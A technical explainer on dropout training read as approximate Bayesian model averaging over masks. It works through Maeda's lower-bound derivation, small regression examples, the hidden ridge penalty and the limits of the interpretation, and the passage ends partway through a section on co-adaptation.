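# Dropout as approximate Bayesian model averaging over features and hidden units

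## What are dropout and Bayesian model averaging?

Dropout is a method for training neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Dropout turns off a random part of the network during each step. This is meant to reduce overfitting, which is when a network matches its training examples closely but does badly on new ones.

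Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. They first tested it on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The best published result for a standard feedforward network, without extra data or other tricks, was 160 errors. Randomly switching off half the hidden units reduced this to about 130, and also switching off a fifth of the input pixels reduced it to about 110. Dropout then became standard practice for roughly a decade. According to *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), the usual share of units switched off in language models fell from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and large language models that pass over their training text only once now mostly do without dropout, because a single pass leaves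 little room for overfitting. In their own experiments, with models of up to 1.4 billion weights, Liu, Bauer and Manning got better models by pretraining without dropout. They still used it for fine-tuning, where the model sees the same examples several times.

Hinton and colleagues also described dropout as a computationally efficient way to average the predictions of a huge number of different networks. Bayesian model averaging is an older, exact method from statistics that weights each model by how probable it is given the data. Maeda (2014), in *A Bayesian Encourages Dropout*, argued that dropout approximates this method.

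### The dropout algorithm

Take a network with one hidden layer. The input x is a list of n numbers, the features. From these the network computes m intermediate numbers h, the hidden units, and from the hidden units the output y:

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

y = σ(W₂h + b₂)

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and σ is a non-linear function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. θ stands for all the weights and offsets, and D for the training data, a set of T inputs paired with their correct outputs.

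Now add a switch to every feature and every hidden unit. A mask z is a list of n + m zeros and ones, one for each switch. Write Z₁ and Z₂ for the diagonal matrices that carry the feature switches and the hidden switches. The network under the mask is

h = σ(W₁Z₁x + b₁)

y = σ(W₂Z₂h + b₂)

so a zero in the mask wipes out whatever that feature or unit would have passed on. The network that remains under one mask is a submodel. The full model is the one whose mask is all ones. The keep probability p is the chance that a switch is on, and the dropout rate is 1 − p. Features and hidden units can have different keep probabilities: for MNIST, Hinton and colleagues kept each pixel with probability 0.8 and each hidden unit with probability 0.5.

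Training then goes as follows.

1. Pick a training example (x, y) at random.
2. Draw a mask z, setting each switch independently to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise.
3. Run the submodel on x and compute log p(y|x, z, θ), the logarithm of the probability that the submodel assigns to the correct output. (For regression this is, up to constants, minus the squared error.)
4. Move θ a small step in the direction that raises this number.
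5. Go back to step 1, with a new example and a new mask, until training has converged.

For prediction, all units stay active and their outgoing weights are multiplied by p. Suppose a hidden unit has output 0.6 and an outgoing weight of 2. In training with p = 0.5, it passes on 1.2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.6. Halving the weight to 1 makes it pass on 0.6 every time. This weight scaling generally only approximates averaging over all the masks. Current practice is mostly to scale up the surviving units' outputs during training instead, to make up for the missing ones, so the finished network needs no rescaling. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) calls this variant "inverted" dropout.

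With n + m switches, each of which has two positions, there are 2^(n+m) masks. Three features and two hidden units already give 32. One of the networks that Hinton and colleagues trained on MNIST had 784 pixels and two hidden layers of 800 units, so its number of masks has 718 digits. They ran 3,000 passes over 60,000 images, which comes to 180 million draws. Practically every submodel therefore finished training without a single step of its own. (Some of the masks are redundant, as Maeda points out. With every hidden unit off, for instance, the feature switches make no difference.)

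An untrained submodel can still predict sensibly because all submodels share the same weights θ, each leaving out only those attached to a switched-off feature or unit. In a one-hidden-layer network with the MNIST keep probabilities, the weight between a given pixel and a given hidden unit is used whenever both are on, which is 40% of the time, and a training step that changes this weight changes it for every submodel that contains the connection. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), the fuller journal account, describes the procedure as training a collection of "thinned" networks with extensive weight sharing, where each network is trained very rarely or never.

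### Averaging two regression models

An example with one feature introduces the Bayesian terms. Suppose we measure y = 0.9, 0.4 and 1.7 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Model A always predicts 0, and model B predicts 0.5x. Both assume normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1 around the prediction. In the notation above, the feature has weight θ = 0.5, and the mask is z = 0 for model A and z = 1 for model B.

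The prior p(z) is the probability of each model before anyone looks at the data; say one half each. The likelihood p(D|z, θ) is the probability (here, strictly, the probability density) that a model assigns to the data that actually came in. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each model after the data:

p(z|D, θ) = p(D|z, θ) p(z) / p(D|θ)

The denominator, p(D|θ), is the marginal likelihood. It is the average of the likelihoods of all the models, each weighted by its prior.

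| | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior | Prediction at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (feature off) | 0.5 | 0.0092 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Model B (feature on) | 0.5 | 0.0480 | 0.84 | 2 |

The marginal likelihood is 0.0286, halfway between the two likelihoods. Bayesian model averaging predicts with both models, weighted by their posteriors, which gives 0.84 × 2 + 0.16 × 0, or about 1.68. Using only the more probable model would give a prediction of 2 and understate the uncertainty. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) make this case for averaging in their tutorial *Bayesian model averaging*, arguing that analysts who select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data become overconfident.

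One more quantity measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution q(z) from a distribution r(z) is

KL(q‖r) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / r(z) )

where the sum runs over all z. It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order. In the example the divergence of the prior from the posterior is 0.31, and that of the posterior from the prior is 0.25. Maeda's derivation relies on this measure, because it replaces the posterior over masks with a simpler trial distribution q(z) and needs to know what the replacement costs.

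The example simplifies by taking the weight 0.5 as given. Ordinarily each model has unknown weights with their own prior, and its likelihood is an average over that prior. Fragoso and Louzada Neto (2015) set out this general form in *Bayesian model averaging*, a review of 587 articles on the method. The choice of prior for the weights then matters a great deal. If model B's weight is unknown and every value between −1 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, B's posterior probability is 0.63. Widening the range to −10 to 10 lowers it to 0.15 on the same three observations. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) warns of this sensitivity and adds that Bayesian model averaging is optimal only if the prior is correct. In Maeda's version of the problem, θ has no prior. All the submodels share a single setting of θ, and the averaging is over masks alone.

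### Why not pick the best mask?

If we treat the masks as competing models, tune the weights for each one, and pick the model that fits best, we always end up with the full model.

In the two-model example, the squared errors add up to 3.86 with the feature off. With the feature on, the best weight is about 0.49 and the sum drops to 0.56. The drop equals (Σxy)²/Σx², which can never be negative because it is a square divided by a positive number. Even if the three y values were pure noise unrelated to x, switching the feature on would lower the error unless Σxy happened to be exactly zero.

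Maeda makes the same point about the network. The full model can compute anything a submodel can, because setting a hidden unit's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as a mask that removes the unit. The highest likelihood over all masks and all θ therefore equals the highest likelihood over θ with every switch on. This argument requires refitting θ, because with the weights held fixed, a submodel can fit the data better than the full model, as model A would have fit better than model B if the measurements had been flat.

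The physicist David MacKay made this point before dropout existed. In *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), he wrote that choosing models by maximum likelihood leads inevitably to implausible models with too many parameters, which generalise poorly. He instead compared models by their averaged likelihood, which he called the evidence. For a model with one unknown weight, the evidence is roughly the best-fit likelihood multiplied by the Occam factor, which is the range of weights still plausible after seeing the data divided by the range allowed before. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets and has a small Occam factor. This factor brought model B down to 0.15 when its range widened.

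Maeda argues for averaging over masks instead of choosing one because a marginal likelihood can account for a model's complexity and a maximum cannot. This protects less against overfitting than MacKay's method does, because θ itself is still fitted. With p = 0.5, the full model has prior probability 1/2^(n+m), so its log-likelihood is reduced by (n + m) log 2 in the marginal likelihood, however many examples there are. MacKay's penalty applies to every weight and grows as the data narrow the range of plausible values.

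How much this matters depends on how scarce the data are. In a comment printed with the tutorial by Hoeting and colleagues, David Draper examined a regression for body fat with 13 predictors and 251 data points. The full model's 90% prediction intervals contained the true value for 95.0% of the cases used in fitting but only 86.4% of the others. With ten times as much simulated data of the same kind, the figures were 90.6% and 89.2%, and the overfitting had almost disappeared.

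### The cheap alternative

Exact averaging over masks is infeasible for any network of useful size. Fragoso and Louzada Neto list the large number of models as a difficulty of Bayesian model averaging even for ordinary regression, where p candidate variables give 2^p models. They add that the evidence for each model rarely has a closed formula. For neural networks, the Bayesian approach Hinton and colleagues had in mind in 2012 was Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample models from the posterior by a long random walk.

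The 2012 paper presents dropout as a simpler substitute for Bayesian model averaging, not as an instance of it, and is clear about the difference. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its posterior probability. Dropout with a rate of 0.5 assumes that all the models will count equally in the final average, and the shared weights are trained accordingly. In the regression example, weighting the models equally would give a prediction of 1 at x = 4, against 1.68 for the Bayesian average. Srivastava and colleagues make the same distinction in the 2014 journal paper, where they call averaging by posterior probability the "gold standard" and say that they approximate an equally weighted geometric mean.

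By the 2012 account, dropout is closer to bagging than to Bayesian model averaging. Bagging trains many models, each on a different random selection of the training cases, and gives them equal votes. Hinton and colleagues called dropout "an extreme form of bagging" in which each model trains on a single case and shares each of its parameters with all the other models. They considered this sharing a much better guard against overfitting than the usual method of pulling weights toward zero. It also makes dropout different from bagging, whose models are separate and can make separate mistakes. Hanada (2026), in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, writes that dropout mimics an ensemble average without the added computation, but differs from one because the parameters are shared.

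Maeda credited the 2012 paper with the Bayesian view of dropout, more firmly than its wording warrants, and said it left open how large the gap is between dropout training and standard Bayesian learning, and how to set or optimise the dropout rate. The second criticism was slightly unfair, because Hinton and colleagues had tried various rates and found that almost all of them helped, though values far from 0.5 tended to do worse in the hidden layers. They also suggested tuning each unit's rate by comparing the network's average score on held-out data with its average score when that unit is present, which made the method work slightly better. But this was a rule of thumb not derived from a posterior, and they had no such rule for the size of the gap.

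## How does averaging over submodels lead to the dropout algorithm?

Maeda starts from the marginal likelihood over masks, which is intractable for a network of useful size, and replaces it with a lower bound that is easier to compute. Maximizing this bound by stochastic gradient ascent gives the dropout training loop. The algebra is short and, apart from some slips in the printed formulas, correct, but in one or two places it proves less than Maeda's wording suggests.

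### Masks as parameters, weights as hyperparameters

In Bayesian statistics, parameters have a prior and receive a posterior, while the analyst sets hyperparameters to a single value, often the one that maximises the marginal likelihood. In Maeda's setup, the mask z is the parameter, and the network's weights θ, which are usually called parameters, are the hyperparameter. This suits dropout, which randomises the masks and ends up with a single setting of the weights.

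The quantity to maximise over θ is the logarithm of the marginal likelihood:

log p(D|θ) = log Σ_z p(z) Π_t p(y_t|x_t, z, θ)

Here t runs over the T training examples and z over all the masks, and each submodel's likelihood is a product over the examples. (Strictly, p(D|θ) is the probability of the outputs given the inputs, because the network has no model of where the inputs come from.)

The product over examples is inside the sum over masks, so a single unknown mask applies to the whole dataset. *Fast dropout training* (Wang and Manning, 2013) had already interpreted the dropout objective as a lower bound on a log marginal likelihood, but that likelihood averages over masks separately for each example. Maeda emphasizes this difference. With a single mask, all the data provide evidence about which mask it is, and averaging over the posterior p(z|D, θ) becomes a Bayesian treatment of which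 features and units to include.

Besides the number of masks, there is a second obstacle to maximising this directly. Training on one example at a time works when the objective is a sum over examples. For a single mask it is one, since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. Here the sum over masks stands between the logarithm and the product, and the objective no longer splits up by example. Differentiating it with respect to the weights (written ∇) gives

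∇ log p(D|θ) = Σ_z p(z|D, θ) ∇ log p(D|z, θ)

Exact training would therefore move the weights along each submodel's gradient, weighted by that submodel's posterior probability. But computing the posterior requires the same intractable sum.

### The lower bound

To get around this, Maeda introduces a trial distribution q(z), which can be any distribution over masks that is easy to work with. E_q denotes the average over masks drawn from q.

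1. The number log p(D|θ) does not depend on z, so averaging it over masks leaves it unchanged: log p(D|θ) = E_q[log p(D|θ)].
2. Let p(D, z|θ) be the joint probability of the data and a mask, which is the prior of the mask times its likelihood. Bayes' rule gives p(D|θ) = p(D, z|θ) / p(z|D, θ) for every mask. Hence log p(D|θ) = E_q[log p(D, z|θ) − log p(z|D, θ)].
3. Subtract log q(z) inside the average and add it back: log p(D|θ) = E_q[log p(D, z|θ) − log q(z)] + E_q[log q(z) − log p(z|D, θ)].
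4. The second average is KL(q‖p(z|D, θ)), the divergence of the trial distribution from the posterior. Call the first average F(q, θ).

So

log p(D|θ) = F(q, θ) + KL(q‖p(z|D, θ))

The log marginal likelihood equals F plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the posterior. This divergence is never negative, so F is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood for any q, and the two are equal only when q is the posterior.

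The printed paper gives the posterior over masks as proportional to Σ_z p(z) Π_t p(y_t|x_t, z, θ). The summation sign is an error, because summing over z gives the marginal likelihood, which is the same for every mask. The posterior is proportional to p(z) Π_t p(y_t|x_t, z, θ), and the rest of the derivation does not rely on the incorrect formula.

Writing the joint probability as prior times likelihood splits F into two parts:

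F(q, θ) = Σ_t E_q[log p(y_t|x_t, z, θ)] − KL(q‖p(z))

The first part is higher when q gives more probability to masks that fit the data. The second part is a penalty that grows as q moves away from the prior. Chang, Rampasek and Goldenberg (2017), in *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models*, write the same objective with its sign reversed and divided by the number of examples, N. This gives the average loss plus KL(q‖p(z))/N, so the penalty per example shrinks as the dataset grows.

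Bounds of this kind are standard in machine learning. Gutmann (2025), in University of Edinburgh lecture slides, derives the bound in one line from the concavity of the logarithm and gives its two current names, the variational free energy and the evidence lower bound. Maeda's derivation is longer, but it also gives the gap between the bound and the quantity it bounds.

The regression with one feature from the previous section is small enough to check all this. Its log marginal likelihood is −3.55.

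| q(feature on) | Average log-likelihood | KL(q‖prior) | F | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the prior) | −3.86 | 0 | −3.86 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | −3.53 | 0.08 | −3.61 | 0.06 |
| 0.84 (the posterior) | −3.30 | 0.25 | −3.55 | 0 |
| 1 | −3.04 | 0.69 | −3.73 | 0.18 |

The average log-likelihood is highest when the feature is always on, but the penalty for departing from the prior moves the best q back to 0.84.

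When q is the prior, the gap is the logarithm of the average likelihood minus the average of the log-likelihoods. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (Melis, Blundell and colleagues, 2018) quotes an approximation for such differences, the variance of the likelihood across masks divided by twice its squared mean. For the regression, this gives 0.23, while the true gap is 0.31. The approximation is rough, but it shows that the gap is small when the submodels assign similar probabilities to the data and grows as those probabilities diverge.

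### From the bound to the update

Now hold q fixed and look for the best θ. The term KL(q‖p(z)) does not contain θ, so only the expected log-likelihood matters:

θ* = argmax_θ Σ_t Σ_z q(z) log p(y_t|x_t, z, θ)

Only the first term depends on θ, though Maeda writes this the wrong way round, as "θ depends only on the first term". The step assumes that neither q nor the prior changes with the weights. Maeda mentions that p(z) could depend on θ, in which case the penalty for q differing from the prior would also affect the weights.

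The logarithm is now inside both sums, which removes the second obstacle. The objective is a double sum over examples and masks, so we can maximize it by stochastic gradient ascent. Each update picks an example t at random, draws a mask z from q, and computes ∇ log p(y_t|x_t, z, θ). On average this equals the gradient of F divided by T, and the constant can go into the step size. Step 4 of the dropout loop moves θ a small distance along this gradient. As usual with stochastic gradient ascent, the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate for the procedure to converge, and in a network with non-linear units it may converge to a local maximum of the bound.

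The algorithm can draw a new mask at every step, even though the model has one mask for the whole dataset, because F averages each example's log-likelihood over q separately, so independent draws estimate it without bias. The new draws are also consistent with a model that has a separate mask for each example. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization*, prove that the expected dropout loss is an upper bound on that model's negative log-likelihood.

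The masks in standard dropout come from independent coin flips with keep probability p, so the remaining task is to choose q accordingly. Maeda sets

q(z) = p(z) = Π_i p^(z_i) (1 − p)^(1 − z_i)

where i runs over all the switches. In print the second exponent is z_i instead of 1 − z_i. Read literally with p = 0.5, that gives an "off" switch the value 1 and an "on" switch the value 0.25, which add up to 1.25. The exponent is correct in a similar formula later in the paper.

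With q equal to the prior, the charge KL(q‖p(z)) is zero, and F reduces to the average log-likelihood over random masks. This is the dropout bound:

Σ_t E_p(z)[log p(y_t|x_t, z, θ)] ≤ log p(D|θ)

Setting q equal to the prior simplifies the formula, but the training procedure does not require it. If the prior kept each switch on with probability 0.9 while the algorithm still used a keep probability of 0.5, the bound would be lower by 0.51 for every switch, but the weight updates would be the same. A dropout run with a keep probability of 0.5 is therefore compatible with many priors over masks, and equating the prior with the distribution the algorithm samples from is a choice of interpretation. The prior does matter for computing the posterior, or for adjusting q to the data, as Maeda goes on to do.

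### A higher bound with a lower marginal likelihood

Dropout training therefore maximises a lower bound on a log marginal likelihood. Maeda also calls maximising the marginal likelihood over θ, for some fixed q, "equivalent" to maximising the expected log-likelihood. The two can have different maximisers because the gap between the log marginal likelihood and the bound is not constant in θ. The gap is the divergence of q from the posterior, and the posterior changes with the weights.

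The effect appears in a slightly larger regression that includes the same feature twice, as two inputs with their own weights θ₁ and θ₂ and their own switches. The dataset repeats each of the three measurements ten times with the same outcomes, giving 30 examples. The best total weight for predicting y from x is still about 0.49. The prior keeps each copy of the feature with probability 0.5, so each of the four masks has prior probability 0.25.

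| θ₁ = θ₂ | Dropout bound | Log marginal likelihood | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | −35.86 | −32.48 | 3.38 |
| 0.49 | −38.61 | −31.05 | 7.56 |

Dropout training moves both weights to 0.32, where the bound is highest. The marginal likelihood is higher when both weights are 0.49, and equally high when one is 0.49 and the other is 0. With both weights at 0.49, the two masks that keep a single copy fit as well as any model can, and the mask that keeps both copies predicts twice the right slope. Thirty examples are enough for the posterior to rule out that mask and the empty one. Dropout still draws those two masks half the time, so the weights it learns are a compromise across all four masks. With only the original three measurements, the bound and the marginal likelihood both peak at 0.32, because three points are too few to rule out much.

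By the identity in step 4, the dropout bound is the log marginal likelihood minus KL(p(z)‖p(z|D, θ)). Training on the bound therefore shifts the weights towards values that keep the posterior close to the prior, where all the submodels fit the data about equally well. This is a kind of regularisation, and perhaps a useful one, but the marginal likelihood does not include it.

Statisticians knew about this bias before dropout existed. In *Two problems with variational expectation maximisation for time-series models*, Turner, Berkes and Sahani studied a time-series model small enough to have an exact likelihood. They compared the likelihood's peaks with those of three lower bounds, each with a different simplified q. They used more than 10,000 samples, so the maximum-likelihood values were practically the true ones. The parameter that governs how strongly one time step carries over into the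 next had a true value of 0.9, and all three bounds peaked below it. In their main example, two of the bounds erred in opposite directions on the observation noise, and the loosest of the three gave the best estimate of it.

They concluded that a bound is good for learning when its gap varies little with the parameters, even if the gap is wide. This qualifies Maeda's argument that a q closer to the posterior gives a training objective presumably closer to the marginal likelihood. The objective does get closer in value, since the gap shrinks, but its maximum may not move closer to that of the marginal likelihood.

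The bound also gives no reason to call any one model the true one. Melis and colleagues proved that the usual dropout objective is a lower bound for a family of models that share the same weights but combine the submodels differently. One member takes the ordinary average of the submodels' probabilities, as Bayesian averaging prescribes. Another takes their geometric average and rescales it to add up to one. After training with dropout, one can therefore choose between these models by their performance on held-out data.

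They also took a trained language model and lowered its dropout rate only during evaluation. The average negative log-probability of the training text (lower is better) fell with each reduction, from 2.88 at the full rate to 2.73 with dropout turned off. They concluded that dropout mainly trains a deterministic network and, to a lesser degree, a range of random ones. These figures measure fit to the training data, so they don't show which way of predicting works best on new text, but they are evidence against the idea that dropout really fits the averaged model.

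The derivation is still valid for every q, even one far from the posterior, so it cannot show that standard dropout's q is close to the posterior. Maeda writes that q "should be close" to the posterior, which is a condition for a small gap between the bound and the evidence. Whether the coin flips meet this condition depends on the data and the weights. The general reading remains in use. For example, *Deep Probabilistic Spatial Modeling for Multivariate Mixed-Type Responses* (2026) treats training with dropout as maximising an evidence lower bound, with a trial distribution over weights. This reading is sound as long as readers don't take it to mean that training maximises the evidence itself.

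### Two approximations in prediction

After training, the Bayesian prediction for a new input x* is the average of the submodels' predictions under the posterior. Write y(x*, z, θ) for the output that the submodel with mask z expects. Then

prediction = Σ_z p(z|D, θ) y(x*, z, θ)

Maeda reaches the usual dropout prediction by two replacements:

Σ_z p(z|D, θ) y(x*, z, θ) ≈ Σ_z q(z) y(x*, z, θ) ≈ y(x*, E_q[z], θ)

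The first step replaces the posterior with the trial distribution. This assumes that the two give similar averages, which is weaker than assuming that they agree on every mask, but nothing in the derivation of the bound ensures it. In the regression with one feature, this step alone changes the prediction at x = 4 from 1.68 to 1.

MC dropout, which averages the outputs of many randomly drawn masks, also replaces the posterior with q. Drawing more masks brings the result closer to the average under q, not the average under the posterior. *Masked Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) identifies this as the key difference between MC dropout and a method that infers the distribution of the masks from the data. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) still compares each dropout mask to a sample from the posterior over the weights, whereas in Maeda's account of standard dropout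 each mask is a sample from the prior.

The second replacement swaps the average over q for one pass through the network with every switch set to its mean, p. This is the weight scaling that Hinton and colleagues used. It is exact if the network has only linear layers and the switches are independent under q, because the average of a product of independent switches is the product of their averages. It therefore introduces no error in the regression, and the prediction stays at 1.

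With a non-linear unit, using the mean mask usually gives a different output from averaging over the submodels. Suppose a sigmoid output has an input of 4 when a single switch is on and 0 when it is off, with p = 0.5. The submodels output 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74, but the mean mask gives an input of 2 and an output of 0.88. Ma and colleagues call this discrepancy the inference gap. It is separate from the gap in the bound, because the mean mask could be inaccurate even with a perfect q, or exact even when q is far from the posterior.

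Maeda notes that the Gaussian approximation of Wang and Manning can replace the mean mask. It treats the total input to the sigmoid as normally distributed with mean μ and variance s², and approximates the average output as σ(μ/√(1 + πs²/8)). For a weighted sum of features, the variance is s² = Σ_i q_i(1 − q_i)(θ_i x_i)², where q_i is the probability that feature i is on. (The printed version omits the summation sign.) In the example, μ is 2 and s² is 4, so the formula gives 0.78. This is closer to the exact average of 0.74 than the mean mask's result, even though a single switch is about the worst case for a normal approximation, which relies on adding many independent terms.

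## Does standard dropout weight submodels by their posterior probability?

Standard dropout does not weight submodels by their posterior probability. It fixes the trial distribution q at the prior before training starts, and the data never change it. With a keep probability of 0.5, every mask has the same weight throughout training and in the final prediction, however well its submodel fits the data. Maeda introduces dropout as averaging in which each model counts "in accordance with the posterior distribution", but later proposes adapting q to the data, which standard dropout does not do.

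The resulting error can be slight or very large. A regression small enough to solve by hand shows both cases.

### Two features, four observations

| Observation | x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The output equals x₁ in every row, so x₂ is useless, and the two features are uncorrelated. The model predicts z₁w₁x₁ + z₂w₂x₂ and assumes normally distributed noise with variance 1. With a keep probability of 0.5, each of the four masks has prior probability 0.25. A submodel's log-likelihood is minus half its total squared error, plus a constant that is the same for every mask.

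Suppose the weights are currently (1, 0.5), which is right for x₁ and wrong for x₂. In each mask's label, 1 means a feature is kept and 0 means it is switched off, so 10 keeps x₁ and switches off x₂.

| Mask | Prediction | Squared error | Log-likelihood | Posterior | Weight under dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 4 | −2 | 0.074 | 0.25 |
| 10 | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.548 | 0.25 |
| 01 | 0.5x₂ | 5 | −2.5 | 0.045 | 0.25 |
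| 11 | x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 1 | −0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 |

Each submodel's posterior probability is its exponentiated log-likelihood (0.135, 1, 0.082 or 0.607) divided by the sum of all four, 1.824. The marginal likelihood is a quarter of that sum, and its logarithm is −0.785. The dropout bound is the unweighted average of the four log-likelihoods, −1.25, which is 0.465 below the log marginal likelihood.

The posterior inclusion probability of x₁ is 0.548 + 0.333 = 0.881, and that of x₂ is 0.378. Dropout sets both to 0.5. This approximation is crude but not absurd, because with only four noisy observations the posterior is still fairly spread out across the submodels.

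If each observation in the dataset is repeated two, five or ten times, every copy adds the same log-likelihoods again. The differences in log-likelihood between masks therefore grow in proportion to the number of copies, and the odds between masks grow exponentially.

| Copies | Posterior of mask 10 | Log marginal likelihood | Dropout bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.548 | −0.785 | −1.25 | 0.465 |
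| 2 | 0.718 | −1.055 | −2.5 | 1.445 |
| 5 | 0.924 | −1.307 | −6.25 | 4.943 |
| 10 | 0.993 | −1.380 | −12.5 | 11.12 |

This is what statisticians mean when they say that a posterior concentrates. With ten copies, mask 10 has nearly all the probability, and dropout still gives it a quarter. The log marginal likelihood levels off near −1.386, which is −log 4, the price of not knowing at the outset which of four masks is right. The bound falls by another 1.25 with every copy, because dropout goes on averaging in three submodels that the data have all but ruled out. (Copying data is an artificial way to get more of it, but on average, fresh measurements with the assumed noise would separate the masks at the same rate.)

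So with the weights fixed, the gap between the bound and the log marginal likelihood grows without limit as data accumulate, unless all the submodels fit equally well.

### The ridge penalty hidden in dropout

So far the weights were given. To find the weights that dropout training reaches, it helps to average over the masks algebraically. Let X be the table of features with one row per observation, x_j its column for feature j, and w the list of weights. For independent switches with keep probability p,

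E‖y − XZw‖² = ‖y − pXw‖² + p(1−p) Σ_j (XᵀX)_jj w_j²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squares and (XᵀX)_jj is the sum of the squared values of feature j.

The derivation starts from the prediction under a random mask, Σ_j z_j w_j x_j, whose mean is pXw. The average squared distance from y to this prediction equals the squared distance from y to the mean prediction, plus the average squared distance between the prediction and its mean. The prediction deviates from its mean by Σ_j (z_j − p) w_j x_j. When we square this and average over masks, the cross terms vanish because the z_j are independent and each z_j − p has mean zero. Each feature therefore contributes p(1−p) w_j²‖x_j‖², where p(1−p) is the variance of z_j and ‖x_j‖² is (XᵀX)_jj.

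At the weights (1, 0.5), the first and second terms are both 1.25. Minus half their sum is −1.25, the dropout bound from the table.

The dropout objective for linear regression is therefore an ordinary squared error plus a penalty on large weights, with no randomness left in it. Since weight scaling predicts with v = pw, it is natural to rewrite it in terms of v:

‖y − Xv‖² + ((1−p)/p) Σ_j (XᵀX)_jj v_j²

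This is a form of ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the squared error to pull the weights toward zero. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes it as ridge regression after normalising each column of X, and *Ridge Regularization* (2020) adds that it coincides with ridge regression when the variables are standardised. Rescaling a feature, say from metres to centimetres, therefore doesn't change this penalty, though it does change a plain ridge penalty.

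Maeda cites a finding by Baldi and Sadowski that dropout regularises most strongly at a rate of 0.5. The factor p(1−p) in the first formula peaks there. But the factor (1−p)/p, which governs the weights used for prediction, keeps rising as the keep probability p falls, from 0.25 at p = 0.8 to 1 at 0.5 and 4 at 0.2.

In the four-observation example with p = 0.5, the average squared error is 4 − 4w₁ + 2w₁² + 2w₂², which is smallest at w = (1, 0). The log marginal likelihood is largest at the same point, because a mask's log-likelihood is −2 + z₁(4w₁ − 2w₁²) − 2z₂w₂², and setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 maximises it for every mask. Dropout and exact maximisation therefore give the same weights, so any difference in their predictions must come from how they weight the masks.

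At x₁ = 1, the submodels that keep x₁ predict 1 and the others predict 0. The posterior probability that x₁ is on is 1/(1 + e⁻²), so exact averaging predicts 0.881. With ten copies of the data, it predicts 1 to eight decimal places. Dropout predicts 0.5 however often the data are repeated, even though the correct answer at x₁ = 1 has been 1 every time.

Unlike dropout, an ordinary ridge penalty shrinks the weights less as the data grow. A fixed penalty of 4v_j² has the same effect as dropout on the original four observations, so it also predicts 0.5. With ten copies of the data, the squared-error term is ten times as large but the penalty is unchanged, so the prediction rises to 0.91. Dropout's penalty contains (XᵀX)_jj, which grows along with the data, so dropout shrinks the weights by the same proportion however many times the data are copied.

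Polson and Sokolov (2017), in *Deep Learning*, interpret this as ridge regression with a g-prior, a normal prior on the weights whose width depends on the observed features and shrinks as the dataset grows. The g-prior uses all of XᵀX and dropout uses only its diagonal, so the match is exact for uncorrelated features and approximate otherwise. For uncorrelated features, the g-prior multiplies each least-squares weight by g/(1+g), which equals p when g = p/(1−p). The ridge interpretation is therefore Bayesian in a sense, but its prior is on the weights, and the masks no longer appear in it.

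The loss of half the signal is also a worst case. A network with many units can spread the same information over several of them. Suppose k features are identical copies and the best total slope is s. Setting the derivative of the average squared error to zero gives each copy the weight s/(1 + (k−1)p), and weight scaling then predicts with the slope

s · kp / (1 + (k−1)p)

For p = 0.5, that is half of s for a single feature, two thirds for two copies and 91% for ten. (The weight 0.32 for the duplicated feature in the previous section is the case k = 2, with s ≈ 0.49.) Dropout is therefore much less biased in the wide, redundant layers where people use it than in this regression with one useful feature.

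The ridge interpretation also holds only for squared error. For linear classifiers, *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that the penalty can be non-convex, can rise and fall as a single weight grows from zero, and in some cases stays bounded however large the weights become. None of this is possible for a ridge penalty. Training also never computes the loss averaged over masks, but applies one random mask after another. Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber therefore analyse the sequence of noisy updates in the linear model directly.

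### Shrinking without selecting

Polson and Sokolov also call dropout a technique for model selection and variable selection. The linear case gives little support for that description. The useless feature x₂ ended with weight zero only because it was exactly uncorrelated with y. Suppose instead that noise makes the measurements y = x₁ + 0.1x₂. Dropout then learns the weights (1, 0.1) and halves both contributions, so the spurious feature keeps 50% of its least-squares weight, the same share as the real one.

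Exact averaging would do somewhat better. At the weights (1, 0.1), the inclusion probability is 0.881 for x₁ and 0.505 for x₂, so the posterior distinguishes the feature that matters from the one that hardly does. But it does not remove x₂. Because the weights are already fitted, the posterior in this example can never push a feature below its prior probability of 0.5. For the same reason, the full model beat every alternative in the search for a single best mask. Removing x₂ would require a penalty for each free weight, like MacKay's Occam factor.

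The shared-mask model does a modest form of selection, since it gives more weight to submodels with informative features as data come in. Standard dropout does not do this, and it applies the same proportional shrinkage to every uncorrelated feature.

### Co-adaptation

As the previous section showed, the dropout bound falls short of the log marginal likelihood by KL(p(z)‖p(z|D, θ)), so training favours weights under which all the submodels fit about equally well. The KL term averages logarithms, so a mask with a posterior probability near zero adds a great deal to it. In the example with ten copies, the two masks without x₁ account for 10.6 of the total gap of 11.12.

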